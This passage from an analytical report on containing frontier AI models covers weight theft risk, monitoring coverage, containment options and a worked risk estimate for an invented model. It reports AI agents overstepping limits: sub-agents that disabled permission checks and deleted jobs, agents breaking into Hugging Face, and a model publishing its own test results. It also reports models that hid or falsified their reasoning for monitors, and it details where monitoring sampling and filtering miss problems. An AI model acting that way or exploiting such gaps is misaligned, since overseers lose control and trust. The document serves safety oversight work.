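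Most of the ten defences are sensible against a remote hacker, but four deal with logins and would do little against somebody who can open the machine that holds the weights. An assessor would need to know the permitted rate and the size of the model to judge the limit on outgoing data.

Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computers from different providers, whose security varies. Models are improving faster than defences, which helps skilled attackers. And stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company closes other ways to access a model's abilities, for example by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder. A company that tightens its public service without also strengthening its weight security may therefore push determined attackers towards the weights.

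In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks for that model, but said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. By August it was using the more capable Model 2 inside the company. thezvi points out that Model 2's weights were still under ASL-3 and thinks their theft would be extremely bad. Anthropic may have fixed the April errors by then, but it had not widened the range of attackers it was trying to stop. It later decided to delay training its next model until security improved, which suggests that it also saw a problem.

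### The dispute over cloud companies' staff

AI developers keep many of their models' weights on machines owned by cloud companies, whose staff have physical access to them. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this puts Anthropic in breach of its own policy. Anthropic has promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and the companies that host its weights could have such teams. The author thinks Anthropic probably couldn't stop those teams from stealing the weights.

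Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the policy update of 14 May 2025 had dealt with this by excluding sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* reads Anthropic as counting employees of cloud companies as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders. On that reading, the policy doesn't promise to stop a theft ordered by a cloud company executive.

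The author finds Anthropic's reading hard to accept. The policy lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers that Anthropic will stop, and few readers would guess that a team at another company counts as an "insider" because Anthropic rents computers from that company. The complaint about the wording is fair, but Anthropic's reading is still possible, since people with physical access to the machines pose much the same technical problem as its own staff.

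The critic says Anthropic broke a promise, and Anthropic says it never made one. This dispute over wording matters little for a containment decision, because either way the company has not shown that its protection would stop a senior person at a cloud company.

A cloud company is also unlikely to decide to steal from its customers, because it could lose its whole business if anyone found out. That risk is less likely to deter a technician whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed or threatened, since the technician doesn't share the company's interests.

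Technical evidence could settle most of this. An assessor should ask whether the weights can ever be read outside a protected area of the chip on the rented machines, whether the cloud company's administrators can switch off the logs, and whether an outside team has tried to steal weights with a data-centre technician's access. Anthropic has said that its providers differ in security, so the answers may vary between buildings, and the weights are only as well protected as they are in the least secure building.

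### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic found a flaw in a data-collection platform. They used the flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model on the developer's servers. According to ai.rud.is, the key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which was accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day.

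Nobody reached the weights. The contractors could ask the model questions, but once Anthropic disabled the key they had nothing left except the answers. The incident was therefore a failure of access control and not a theft of the kind that RAND's levels measure. (An assessor counting such failures should match the date, route and duration of each account, because a press report and a company's disclosure may describe the same event.)

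The contractors could still have done damage because, as thezvi notes, their conversations with the model were unrestricted. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agrees that probably nobody used the access for biological weapons, and would worry far more that somebody had collected the model's answers to train another model.

Slow detection accounted for almost all of the two weeks the model was exposed, since Anthropic needed only 90 minutes to respond. A similar delay in detecting the theft of weights would be dangerous, because nine days could be enough to copy a large model even at one megabit a second. Anthropic presumably watches its weights more closely than a contractor's platform, but an assessor should ask how long a slow copy could continue before anyone noticed, and ask to see a test.

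### The record of stolen weights

There is little public evidence of stolen weights. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reported in autumn 2026 that few cases were known, although OpenAI and Anthropic had complained of many attempts to distil their models. As newmoney's *Financial Times* explains, the December assessments concerned how well the companies could resist an attack and did not find that anyone had stolen a model. The best-known loss is still the Llama leak of 2023.

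This record is fairly good evidence that criminals haven't been selling or publishing the weights of leading closed models, because buyers would talk and copies would spread. It is much weaker evidence that spies haven't stolen them, because spies have good reason to keep a theft secret.

Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance that somebody has stolen a particular model, and then hears of no theft.

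| Type of theft | Chance that it would have become public | Chance of theft after hearing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The thief publishes or resells the weights | 90% | About 2% |
| The thief keeps them secret | 30% | About 15% |

The figures are invented, but the rows would differ in the same way with any plausible figures. The SolarWinds hackers stayed hidden for about 14 months. If a thief copied a model in December 2026 and stayed hidden for as long, the public would hear of it in February 2028. The developer might also know about the theft and not disclose it, because California's reporting rules are narrow and may not require it to.

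A clean record also doesn't show that models will be safe from theft in future, because they have become much more valuable to steal. Attackers who ignored the models of 2024 may want to steal one that can break into well-defended systems.

### Checking that somebody is watching the model

An assessor also has to check how well the company monitors the model itself. Anthropic's August report gives unusually precise figures for this. ai.rud.is lists how much of Anthropic's internal use its automatic monitors examine afterwards.

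| Internal use of the models | Share that the monitors examine |
| --- | --- |
| Answers with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | All |
| Other answers with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Potentially harmful tool use in the most common coding agents | 25% |
| Other use with signs of tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, and not consistently |

These rates matter most when a model does something harmful only a few times. If a run contains ten harmful actions and the monitor picks actions at random, it has about a 94% chance of examining at least one of them at a 25% sampling rate, but only about a 2% chance at 0.2%. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in the part that the company sampled at 0.2%.

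A monitoring system can examine an action and still fail to catch a problem. After the first monitor flags cases, a second stage of software filters out false alarms before staff review about 50 cases a week. thezvi reports that this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that it also threw out most of the real problems in two of the company's tests. Some filtering is unavoidable because people can't read everything, so an assessor should ask what share of planted problems reaches a person, as well as what share the first monitor flags.

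An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Staff found out because one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company says new blocking controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such computers.

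### Who does the checking

A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to get past Anthropic's monitoring. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Anthropic already knew its monitoring had more severe weaknesses, so it is only limited reassurance that the new ones were milder.

METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no fault with how Anthropic had presented its evidence on automated research. It recommended larger staff surveys with more detailed answer options, along with other evidence that might give an earlier warning. This review and the one by Jurkovic and colleagues are valuable for judging what a model can do and how it behaves, but neither was designed to test whether a thief could get the weights.

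Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, under a power it gained in April. It did not, as thezvi notes, though he would have. This power is a better safeguard than relying on the company to invite a review voluntarily, because the company can't quietly skip an awkward one, but only if the Trust is prepared to use it.

Outside audits would be easier to compare if auditors graded them by the access they had.

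| Auditor's access | What the auditor can establish |
| --- | --- |
| Published documents | Whether the company's claims fit together |
| Unredacted documents and interviews | Whether the redactions hide serious gaps |
| Logs, settings and permission to attack | Whether the controls work during the test |
| A lasting place inside the company | Whether the controls keep working as models and staff change |

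Most people who comment publicly on Anthropic's security have only the lowest grade of access, while the three weeks of attacks on its monitoring involved access close to the third grade. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has called for access nearer the highest grade. Daily Sabah reports that he wants independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems so they can assess both the models and the safety measures.

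Embedded evaluators could see a control fail during normal operations, when nobody had prepared for a test. But each would also be another insider whom a spy could recruit. They should be able to read logs and settings but not the weights, and the company shouldn't be able to dismiss them for an unwelcome finding or block them from publishing it.

Governments can also ask companies how they protect their models. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper reports that Khanna requested details of their defences and data on every known attempt by China or other hostile parties to illegally access their weights. Khanna warned that theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead. The companies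 did not immediately respond to Alper's requests for comment.

Khanna was right to ask about attempts as well as successes, since attempts can show who is interested and which routes they try. But raw counts could mislead. A company with good monitoring might report 200 attempts, while a careless one might report only five because it missed the rest. It would be more useful to know how far each attempt got, how long it lasted and whether the company or somebody else discovered it.

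### Signs of a weak check

A developer that grades itself has a conflict of interest, and using its own model as the reviewer doesn't remove it. Anthropic had Claude review part of the August report. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes, and Claude began by pointing out the conflict. Claude still criticized the report, and Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. Claude described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an informative incident in full. A review like this can catch conclusions that go beyond the evidence, but it can't establish whether a door is locked or a log is complete, and Claude may share the blind spots of the models it is assessing.

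Another warning sign is a control that stops keeping records when it fails. During the eleven months in which contractors used Anthropic's models without the biological weapons filters, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so anyone who checked those records would have seen no problem. An assessor should ask how the company would know if each important control stopped working, and should be wary if the company relies on the control to report its own failure.

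Redactions are harder to judge, because some are needed to keep thieves from learning exactly where a company's defences have gaps. Anthropic attached caveats to six of its ten named controls, but redacted all the caveats and did not say which controls they applied to. Some of the caveats may be trivial. But if the six controls are distributed at random among the ten, the chance that any particular three controls are all free of caveats is only about 3%, so an argument that depends on several controls working together is hard to trust.

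Anthropic has already used a better method for its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). It showed all the redacted text to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. An outside reviewer could review the hidden caveats about weight security in the same way and publish a short verdict on whether they change the security level, without revealing them. Until that happens, the containment decision should rest on the highest level that someone outside the company has confirmed.

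## Choosing how tightly to hold the model

When a model needs more protection than it has, the developer can improve the protection, limit the model's use until the protection is ready, or accept the gap. Limits range from selling the model to fewer customers to destroying every copy. Different limits reduce different dangers, so a developer can adopt a costly one without reducing the danger that worries the assessor most.

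### Seven options

| Option | Effect on theft | Effect on unsupervised operation | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public release with filters | None; many servers hold the weights | None | Filters block some legitimate requests |
| Release to vetted users | Slightly lower risk if fewer servers hold the weights | Little | Lost sales; many defenders go without |
| Internal use only | Somewhat lower risk, for the same reason | Little, or a higher risk if staff give the model more access | All sales of the model |
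| Internal use by few people on isolated machines | Much lower risk | Lower risk, because the model can reach less | Slower research |
| No use while security improves | None unless the copies go into secure storage | No risk while the model is off | Delayed work and a shrinking lead |
| Halt to training | Nobody can steal the stronger model that training would have produced | No risk from the halted run | A shrinking lead |
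| Deletion | No risk, unless somebody already has a copy | No risk, with the same exception | The cost of training, and the chance to study the model |

A developer can combine these options. For example, it can halt the training of its next model while it keeps selling the current one, but the halt does nothing to protect the model already on sale.

The risk of theft depends partly on how many data centres hold the weights. Suppose each one has a 1% chance a year of losing them, independently of the others. A public product that runs in 20 data centres then has an 18% chance a year of being stolen from at least one, while a research model kept in two has a 2% chance. Withdrawing a product from sale therefore reduces the risk of theft only if the developer also deletes the copies that served customers.

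### Restricting who can use the model

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave access only to a small group of large technology companies. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to strengthen their systems first, according to *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026). Many other digital services depend on these companies' software, so a single repair could protect many users.

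A head start like this lasts only until attackers have a comparable model. Suppose defenders repair 10% of the remaining flaws each week. After four months, about 17% of the original flaws would be left, but a thief who took the weights after one month would find about 66% still open. A developer that limits access to give defenders time therefore has to guard the weights at least as carefully as it screens users. Screening can fail too, as it did when contractors reached Mythos Preview through a flaw in a data-collection platform.

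OpenAI mainly restricted Astra's features. After confirming that the model was Critical for hacking, OpenAI released it for ordinary work but limited the strongest hacking features to a small group of testers. This loses much less revenue than withholding the whole model. However, anyone who stole Astra's weights would get the hacking abilities too, so the weights need as much protection as if OpenAI had never released the model.

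A developer can also postpone a release until its filters are good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause delayed some launches, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

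### Why withholding a model is not containment

Anthropic said in August that it had no plan to release Model 2, but its staff were using the model "heavily" for coding, data generation and long tasks with tools, Axios reported. The company said it trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to release, so an outsider can't infer that it thought Model 2 too dangerous to sell. Although customers couldn't use the model, it was still running with access to Anthropic's own work.

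OpenAI gave a safety reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The halt protected customers from that behaviour but did not by itself change how the model might behave inside OpenAI.

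The insiders who told Mills about the debate over keeping future models internal said that the most advanced internal models were difficult or even impossible to contain in tests. They said some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The insiders disagreed about whether researchers could solve these control problems.

These accounts come from unnamed people, and the companies haven't published the tests behind them. They are good evidence that many insiders are alarmed, but weaker evidence of what any particular model can do. If they are right, they also count against keeping models internal, because the failures happened inside the companies.

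Anthropic replied to Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". That is a good reason not to treat internal use as containment, but a poor argument for release, because keeping a model internal does stop customers from misusing it and rivals from training their own models on its answers. The developer still has to deal with theft and the model's own conduct.

An agent that a developer uses internally may have access to the developer's training code and chips, often with fewer guardrails, while a customer's agent can usually reach only the files and tools the customer connects. In Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the Hugging Face break-in to a new aircraft that crashes during a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

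Some of the people Mills describes would keep the models inside the companies and offer outsiders narrow products for business, science or mathematics. A hospital could submit its software and receive a list of flaws with repairs, but couldn't ask the model for anything else. This would reduce misuse and spread some of the benefits. But Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that researchers see risks even in internal testing and use, and narrow products wouldn't remove those.

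### Access rules for internal use

A developer that keeps using the model internally needs rules for both staff and agents. Two people should approve any action that could expose the weights or remove a major safeguard, such as copying the model to a new data centre or turning off a filter. A copy of the model should not count as one of the two. If each approver would wrongly accept one bad request in 20, and they judge independently, both would accept only one in 400. In practice the second person often trusts the first, so the benefit is smaller. Reserving the rule for rare, serious actions helps, because people who approve 50 requests a day soon stop reading them.

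The developer should keep as few copies as the work allows, record an owner and an expiry date for each, and delete each copy when its project ends. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which removes some routes into its systems. The new code will have flaws too, particularly because Claude is helping to write it quickly, so outside testers should attack it before the company relies on it.

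A model should start with no network access, and staff should add only the connections a task needs. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet. It then restored a narrower and safer way to run code and assessed each kind of work before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Starting with everything off is safer than closing connections one by one, because staff will notice if a connection they need is missing but may never notice a dangerous one they forgot to close.

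Agents should have their own permissions and shouldn't inherit those of the employee who starts them. A researcher may be allowed to delete files across a project, but an agent that draws charts only needs to read the results. An agent shouldn't be able to start other agents with more permissions than its own. OpenAI has reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that remain active when nobody is using them. If an agent needs a database for one hour a week, a permission that expires after that hour is active for only 0.6% of the week.

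Staff may also weaken these limits by mistake. Anthropic said in August that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such controls are more dependable than a written policy, which an employee in a hurry can forget.

Monitoring should be in place before more people use the model. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Monitoring is still incomplete, so the other rules have to limit the damage an unnoticed agent could do.

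A small trial can't show that wide use is safe. Even after 3,000 runs without a serious incident, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000, which is too high for a model that runs in thousands of copies. A developer should therefore expand use in steps, for example from 10 people to 100 and then 1,000, and decide in advance which events will stop the expansion.

### Pausing use or training

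The quickest way to stop a model from misbehaving is to turn it off. OpenAI did this with the unreleased model that had published its own test results. The company recorded the model's misbehaviour, improved its safeguards and returned the model to internal use. One employee, quoted by Transformer, thought it a good sign that OpenAI had withdrawn a popular system even though this slowed its own research. But the public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened and had no way to check whether the new safeguards were good enough.

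Pausing reinforcement learning immediately reduces the danger from the model's own conduct. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks, often using tools, and receives rewards for success, so it can cause harm before training is finished. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and doesn't act on anything. Delaying pretraining prevents a new and more capable set of weights from existing before the developer can protect them.

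*OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The main reasons it gave were the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical for hacking. It also said that rapid progress in its research had made better safeguards more urgent.

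Anthropic paused only the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. By the end of August most training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier. Anthropic designed the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. This matters because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid being caught instead of learning to behave.

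A partial pause like this is less disruptive than stopping everything. It works if the developer knows which environments are dangerous, so it suits a model with a known fault better than one that has begun to misbehave in unexpected places.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining gave it time to improve the next models' alignment and to protect their weights. The company was also moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain, but it suggests the delay had a practical purpose, since much of this work is easier to finish before there are new weights to protect.

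*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An embedded evaluator could confirm when training starts and which security improvements the company finished beforehand.

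Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But index funds also had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches notes, so the rise is poor evidence of how much investors thought the delay would cost.

Anthropic is also trying a shorter pause. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though staff can use it for safety work. This gives them time to find faults in the model before it influences later ones. The pause has mattered more since November, when Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

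Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Suppose each generation takes 120 days and depends entirely on help from the previous one. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research. Two weeks is long enough to find obvious misbehaviour but probably too short to find faults that appear only in long projects.

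### Secure storage and deletion

A developer that stops using a model can store it much more securely than a model that serves customers. It can encrypt one copy, disconnect it from every network, and divide the key among five people so that any three can restore it. If each person independently has a 5% chance of giving up their share to a thief, the thief has about a 0.1% chance of getting at least three shares. The thief would still need to reach the encrypted copy. The developer also has to destroy all other copies, or the secure storage achieves very little.

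Deleting the model removes the need to trust the storage, but the developer has to find every copy and decide what to do with any smaller models trained on the deleted model's answers. If the developer has always encrypted the weights, it can destroy the keys instead, which makes even a forgotten encrypted copy unreadable. Neither method affects a copy that a thief has already decrypted.

Deleting a model may be a more serious loss to safety research than the financial cost. Anthropic's researchers could not have rerun the Mythos 5 incident without the model. Deletion also doesn't erase what the staff know, so the company or a rival could build a similar model later. Deletion makes most sense when the developer can't store the weights safely and has little to learn from them. If the main danger is what the model does while running, storing it securely removes that danger and lets researchers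 study it later.

### The case for wider access

Defenders need strong models too. Some security experts and software developers told Nolan in April that the world would be safer if everyone could use Mythos to find and repair flaws, not just Anthropic's chosen partners. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a related argument for open-weight models in a letter described by CBS News. They wrote that defenders need models with abilities comparable to the attackers' to detect and simulate new threats. Hugging Face's reliance on open-weight models after the break-in supports their argument.

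This is a good argument for giving more defenders access, but it doesn't show that developers should publish the weights. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can serve thousands of defenders, watch for misuse and withdraw access. Once the weights are public, it can't monitor or cut off people who run their own copies. Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that open-weight models make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Amodei runs a company that sells closed models and several of the signatories sell the chips or computing that open models use.

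Open models may also make the restriction less useful. Nolan reports that AISLE, an AI security firm, found that openly available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted when it announced Mythos. But the researchers made the task much easier by showing the models pieces of code they already knew contained the flaws. Suppose a program is divided into 2,000 pieces, one of which has a flaw. A model that wrongly flags 5% of the clean pieces will raise about 100 false alarms, and somebody has to investigate each one to find the real flaw. Anthropic says Mythos could search a large program and test the attack by itself.

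AISLE's result therefore shows that skilled people can get closer to Mythos's performance with open models by doing more of the work themselves. This weakens the case for keeping Mythos from expert attackers more than the case for keeping it from unskilled ones.

Restricted access also concentrates power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan it was striking that society depends on the judgement of a few private actors "who aren't accountable to the public". Keeping a model internal can make this worse, because the company then has an ability nobody else can use. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", but they don't decide who gets to use its models. A company that restricts a model should at least publish its rules for admitting users, and let a public body hear appeals from hospitals, water companies and others it turns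 away.

Giving control to a government wouldn't remove the danger of theft. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely believed the US National Security Agency developed. Attackers later used some of the code in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks in recent history. A government would need to give a model's weights the same protection as a company would.

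Others object that holding a model back achieves little if rivals continue. Axios notes that Anthropic used this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he thinks development must slow enough for companies to manage the danger.

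The strength of this objection depends on how long the pause is and which rival matters. Amodei said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, while Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only about 12% to 23% of the lead over China. Fear of falling behind China is therefore a weak reason to refuse a short delay, but a much better one to refuse a year-long pause. If the delay prevents China from stealing the weights, it may protect the lead.

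Withholding a model from customers may not slow its developer down. While Anthropic kept Model 2 internal, its researchers could still use it. An AI analyst told Axios that if other companies slowed down and Anthropic didn't pause internally, Anthropic would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. A company that claims to be slowing down should therefore say whether the limits apply to its own research or only to sales.

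Warnings about dangerous models can also work as advertising. Tangermann's *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI* reports that David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, wrote that people were wondering whether Anthropic was the industry's "boy who cried wolf". He warned that the company would lose credibility if the threats from Mythos didn't materialise. That would be an unfair test, because the restriction is meant to prevent them. If defenders repair the flaws in time, outsiders can't tell a successful restriction from a false alarm.

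Independent testing is a better way to judge the warning than Anthropic's motive, because a warning can help sales and still be true. AISI found that Mythos was a clear advance on earlier models at hacking, so Anthropic's claim didn't rest only on its own word. The restriction also appears to have set Anthropic back. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. That estimate comes from Anthropic's chief executive and is hard to check.

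### When to loosen or tighten the limits

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei has suggested regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". He prefers this approach to limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research, because it gives them a reason to build safer technology. A developer can apply the same principle to its own models, but needs a separate condition for each kind of limit.

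| Limit | Reasons to loosen it | Reasons to tighten it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may use the model | The filters withstand outside attacks, or defenders have repaired most of the flaws that the model can find | Customers get past the filters, or tests reveal a new dangerous ability |
| What the model may do inside the company | Staff catch nearly all planted misbehaviour, and wider use brings no serious incident | An agent exceeds its permissions or runs without monitoring |
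| Where the weights may be | Outsiders confirm that every copy has the required security level | An intruder gets near the weights, or staff find an unlisted copy |
| Whether to train a stronger model | Protection for that model is ready before training starts | The model may pass a threshold before its protection is ready |

Reducing one danger shouldn't lead a developer to relax the limits that guard against another. Better filters can justify selling a model to more people, but not letting more employees copy the weights. Months of good behaviour in internal use may justify giving a model wider permissions, but it would still be just as useful to a thief. If an equally capable open-weight model exists, theft of the closed model is less dangerous, but letting the closed model run unsupervised is no safer.

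Tightening controls on a model should be quick and easy. Suppose a three-day pause costs $60 million and, if the alarm is real, prevents a serious incident that would cause $10 billion in damage. The pause is worth its cost whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.6%. The security staff on duty should therefore be able to stop a model without asking a product manager. Restarting it should require approval from two senior people and evidence that the fault is gone.

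Every limit should also have regular reviews, perhaps every 30 days for a pause and every three months for restricted access. Without them, a temporary pause can become permanent because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it. If the developer can't show that the reason for a limit no longer applies, it should keep the limit and publish what evidence would end it.

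## A worked decision for an invented model

Suppose a developer has finished training a model called Heron. Both are invented to show the method, as is every probability given for them. Heron can help a trained biologist through a few difficult steps, sometimes breaks into well-defended networks, and does a good part of its developer's research but not most of it. The developer wants to run it in five data centres. Outside testers have confirmed that all five are at SL3, so Heron starts with protection at least as good as the December 2026 assessments reported for OpenAI and Anthropic.

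The developer's board will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance a year (0.0001) that Heron causes a catastrophe.

### The result at SL3

The assessor uses a shortened form of the theft formula, multiplying three probabilities for each route and adding the results. "Harmful use" means that a thief can run Heron and would attempt or risk mass harm. "Disaster" means that Heron supplies what the thief lacked and defences then fail.

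| Route | Theft, or lapse in supervision | Harmful use or conduct | Disaster | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A criminal group steals Heron | 2% | 20% | 5% | 0.0002 |
| A state steals Heron | 20% | 5% | 2% | 0.0002 |
| Heron runs unsupervised | 10% | 1% | 5% | 0.00005 |
| Total | | | | 0.00045 |

The total is 4.5 times the tolerance, so Heron fails. The two theft routes contribute equally because the state is ten times as likely to get the weights, but a theft by the criminals is ten times as likely to end in catastrophe.

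The disaster column should count only disasters that would not have happened without Heron. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) does this by first estimating what attackers achieve with little or no AI, and then how much a model adds. It also breaks each route into parts such as the number of attackers and how often each one tries. Heron's 2% for criminals could come from 20 groups that each have a 0.1% chance of success. This split gives a reviewer something to check, because police and security firms know more about the number of capable groups than about the overall chance of theft.

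### The result at SL4

The developer now considers raising all five data centres to SL4 and giving staff and agents narrower access. The assessor thinks this would cut the chance of theft by criminals to 0.2% and by a state to 5%, and halve the chance that the model runs unsupervised in a data centre.

| Route | SL3 | SL4 | SL4, if the state's chance of disaster is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
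| Criminal group | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| State | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.00025 |
| Unsupervised | 0.00005 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |
| Total | 0.00045 | 0.000095 | 0.000295 |
| Within 0.0001? | No | Narrowly | No |

At SL4, Heron passes with 5% to spare. A reviewer then objects that the 2% chance of disaster assigned to the state is too low, because Heron might speed up a rival's AI research more than the assessor assumed. If that chance is 10%, the total is almost three times the tolerance and SL4 is no longer enough.

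If everything else stays fixed, Heron fails once the state's chance of disaster exceeds 2.2%, well below 10%. Nobody can tell 2% from 2.2% for an event that has never occurred, so the pass at SL4 means very little.

Other industries wouldn't treat a pass like this as sufficient. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that safety engineers usually put a middle region between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk. A risk in that region is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. Heron's developer would still have to adopt any further protection that was reasonably practicable.

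### What the developer can still change

If the reviewer is right about the 10%, the state's chance of theft has to fall from 5% to about 1.1%. Using fewer copies might achieve that. Suppose the 5% comes from five data centres, each with about a 1% chance. If the developer keeps Heron in only one of them, and the criminals' chance also falls to a fifth, the total drops to 0.000079 and Heron passes. But this assumes that a state would have to break into each building separately. If it gets in through a supplier or an administrator common to all five, removing Heron from four of them hardly helps.

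Delay reduces the yearly risk only if something improves in the meantime. Defenders might repair enough software to bring the state's chance of disaster back to 2.2%, or the developer might finish stronger security. The developer could also reduce the risk by making a less capable model, for example one never trained to do AI research. If no version passes, the only option left is to not train such a model. That removes all three routes for Heron, though not for a rival's equivalent.

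### The months before SL4 is ready

The tolerance covers a whole year, and six months at SL3 would carry a risk of 0.000225, more than twice that tolerance. Even with the original 2% figure, the developer could run Heron at SL3 for only about five days before moving it to SL4 for the rest of the year.

Partial measures are worth taking, but they don't close the gap. In 2024, RAND listed several that it thought companies could introduce within a year, including fewer authorised staff, an insider-threat programme and interfaces that make weights harder to copy. If these halved both chances of theft at SL3, Heron's total would still be 0.00025.

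A version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from before the 2026 rewrite promised, in this situation, to "reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the required safeguards were in place. For Heron, that means switching the model off, keeping one encrypted copy offline and destroying the rest.

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, points out that secure data centres take years to build, while leading models advance in months. A developer that has to wait two years for SL4 will be tempted to revisit its guesses, and a small change to one of them is enough to turn a failure into a pass. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that numerical limits can give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. The assessor should therefore settle the figures before anyone calculates the total, and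 record the evidence for any later change.

### What the multiplication hides

Multiplying single guesses gives an answer that looks more certain than it is and is often too low. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range as well as a most likely value. A computer then draws a random value from each range and calculates a total, repeating this thousands of times to produce a spread of totals.

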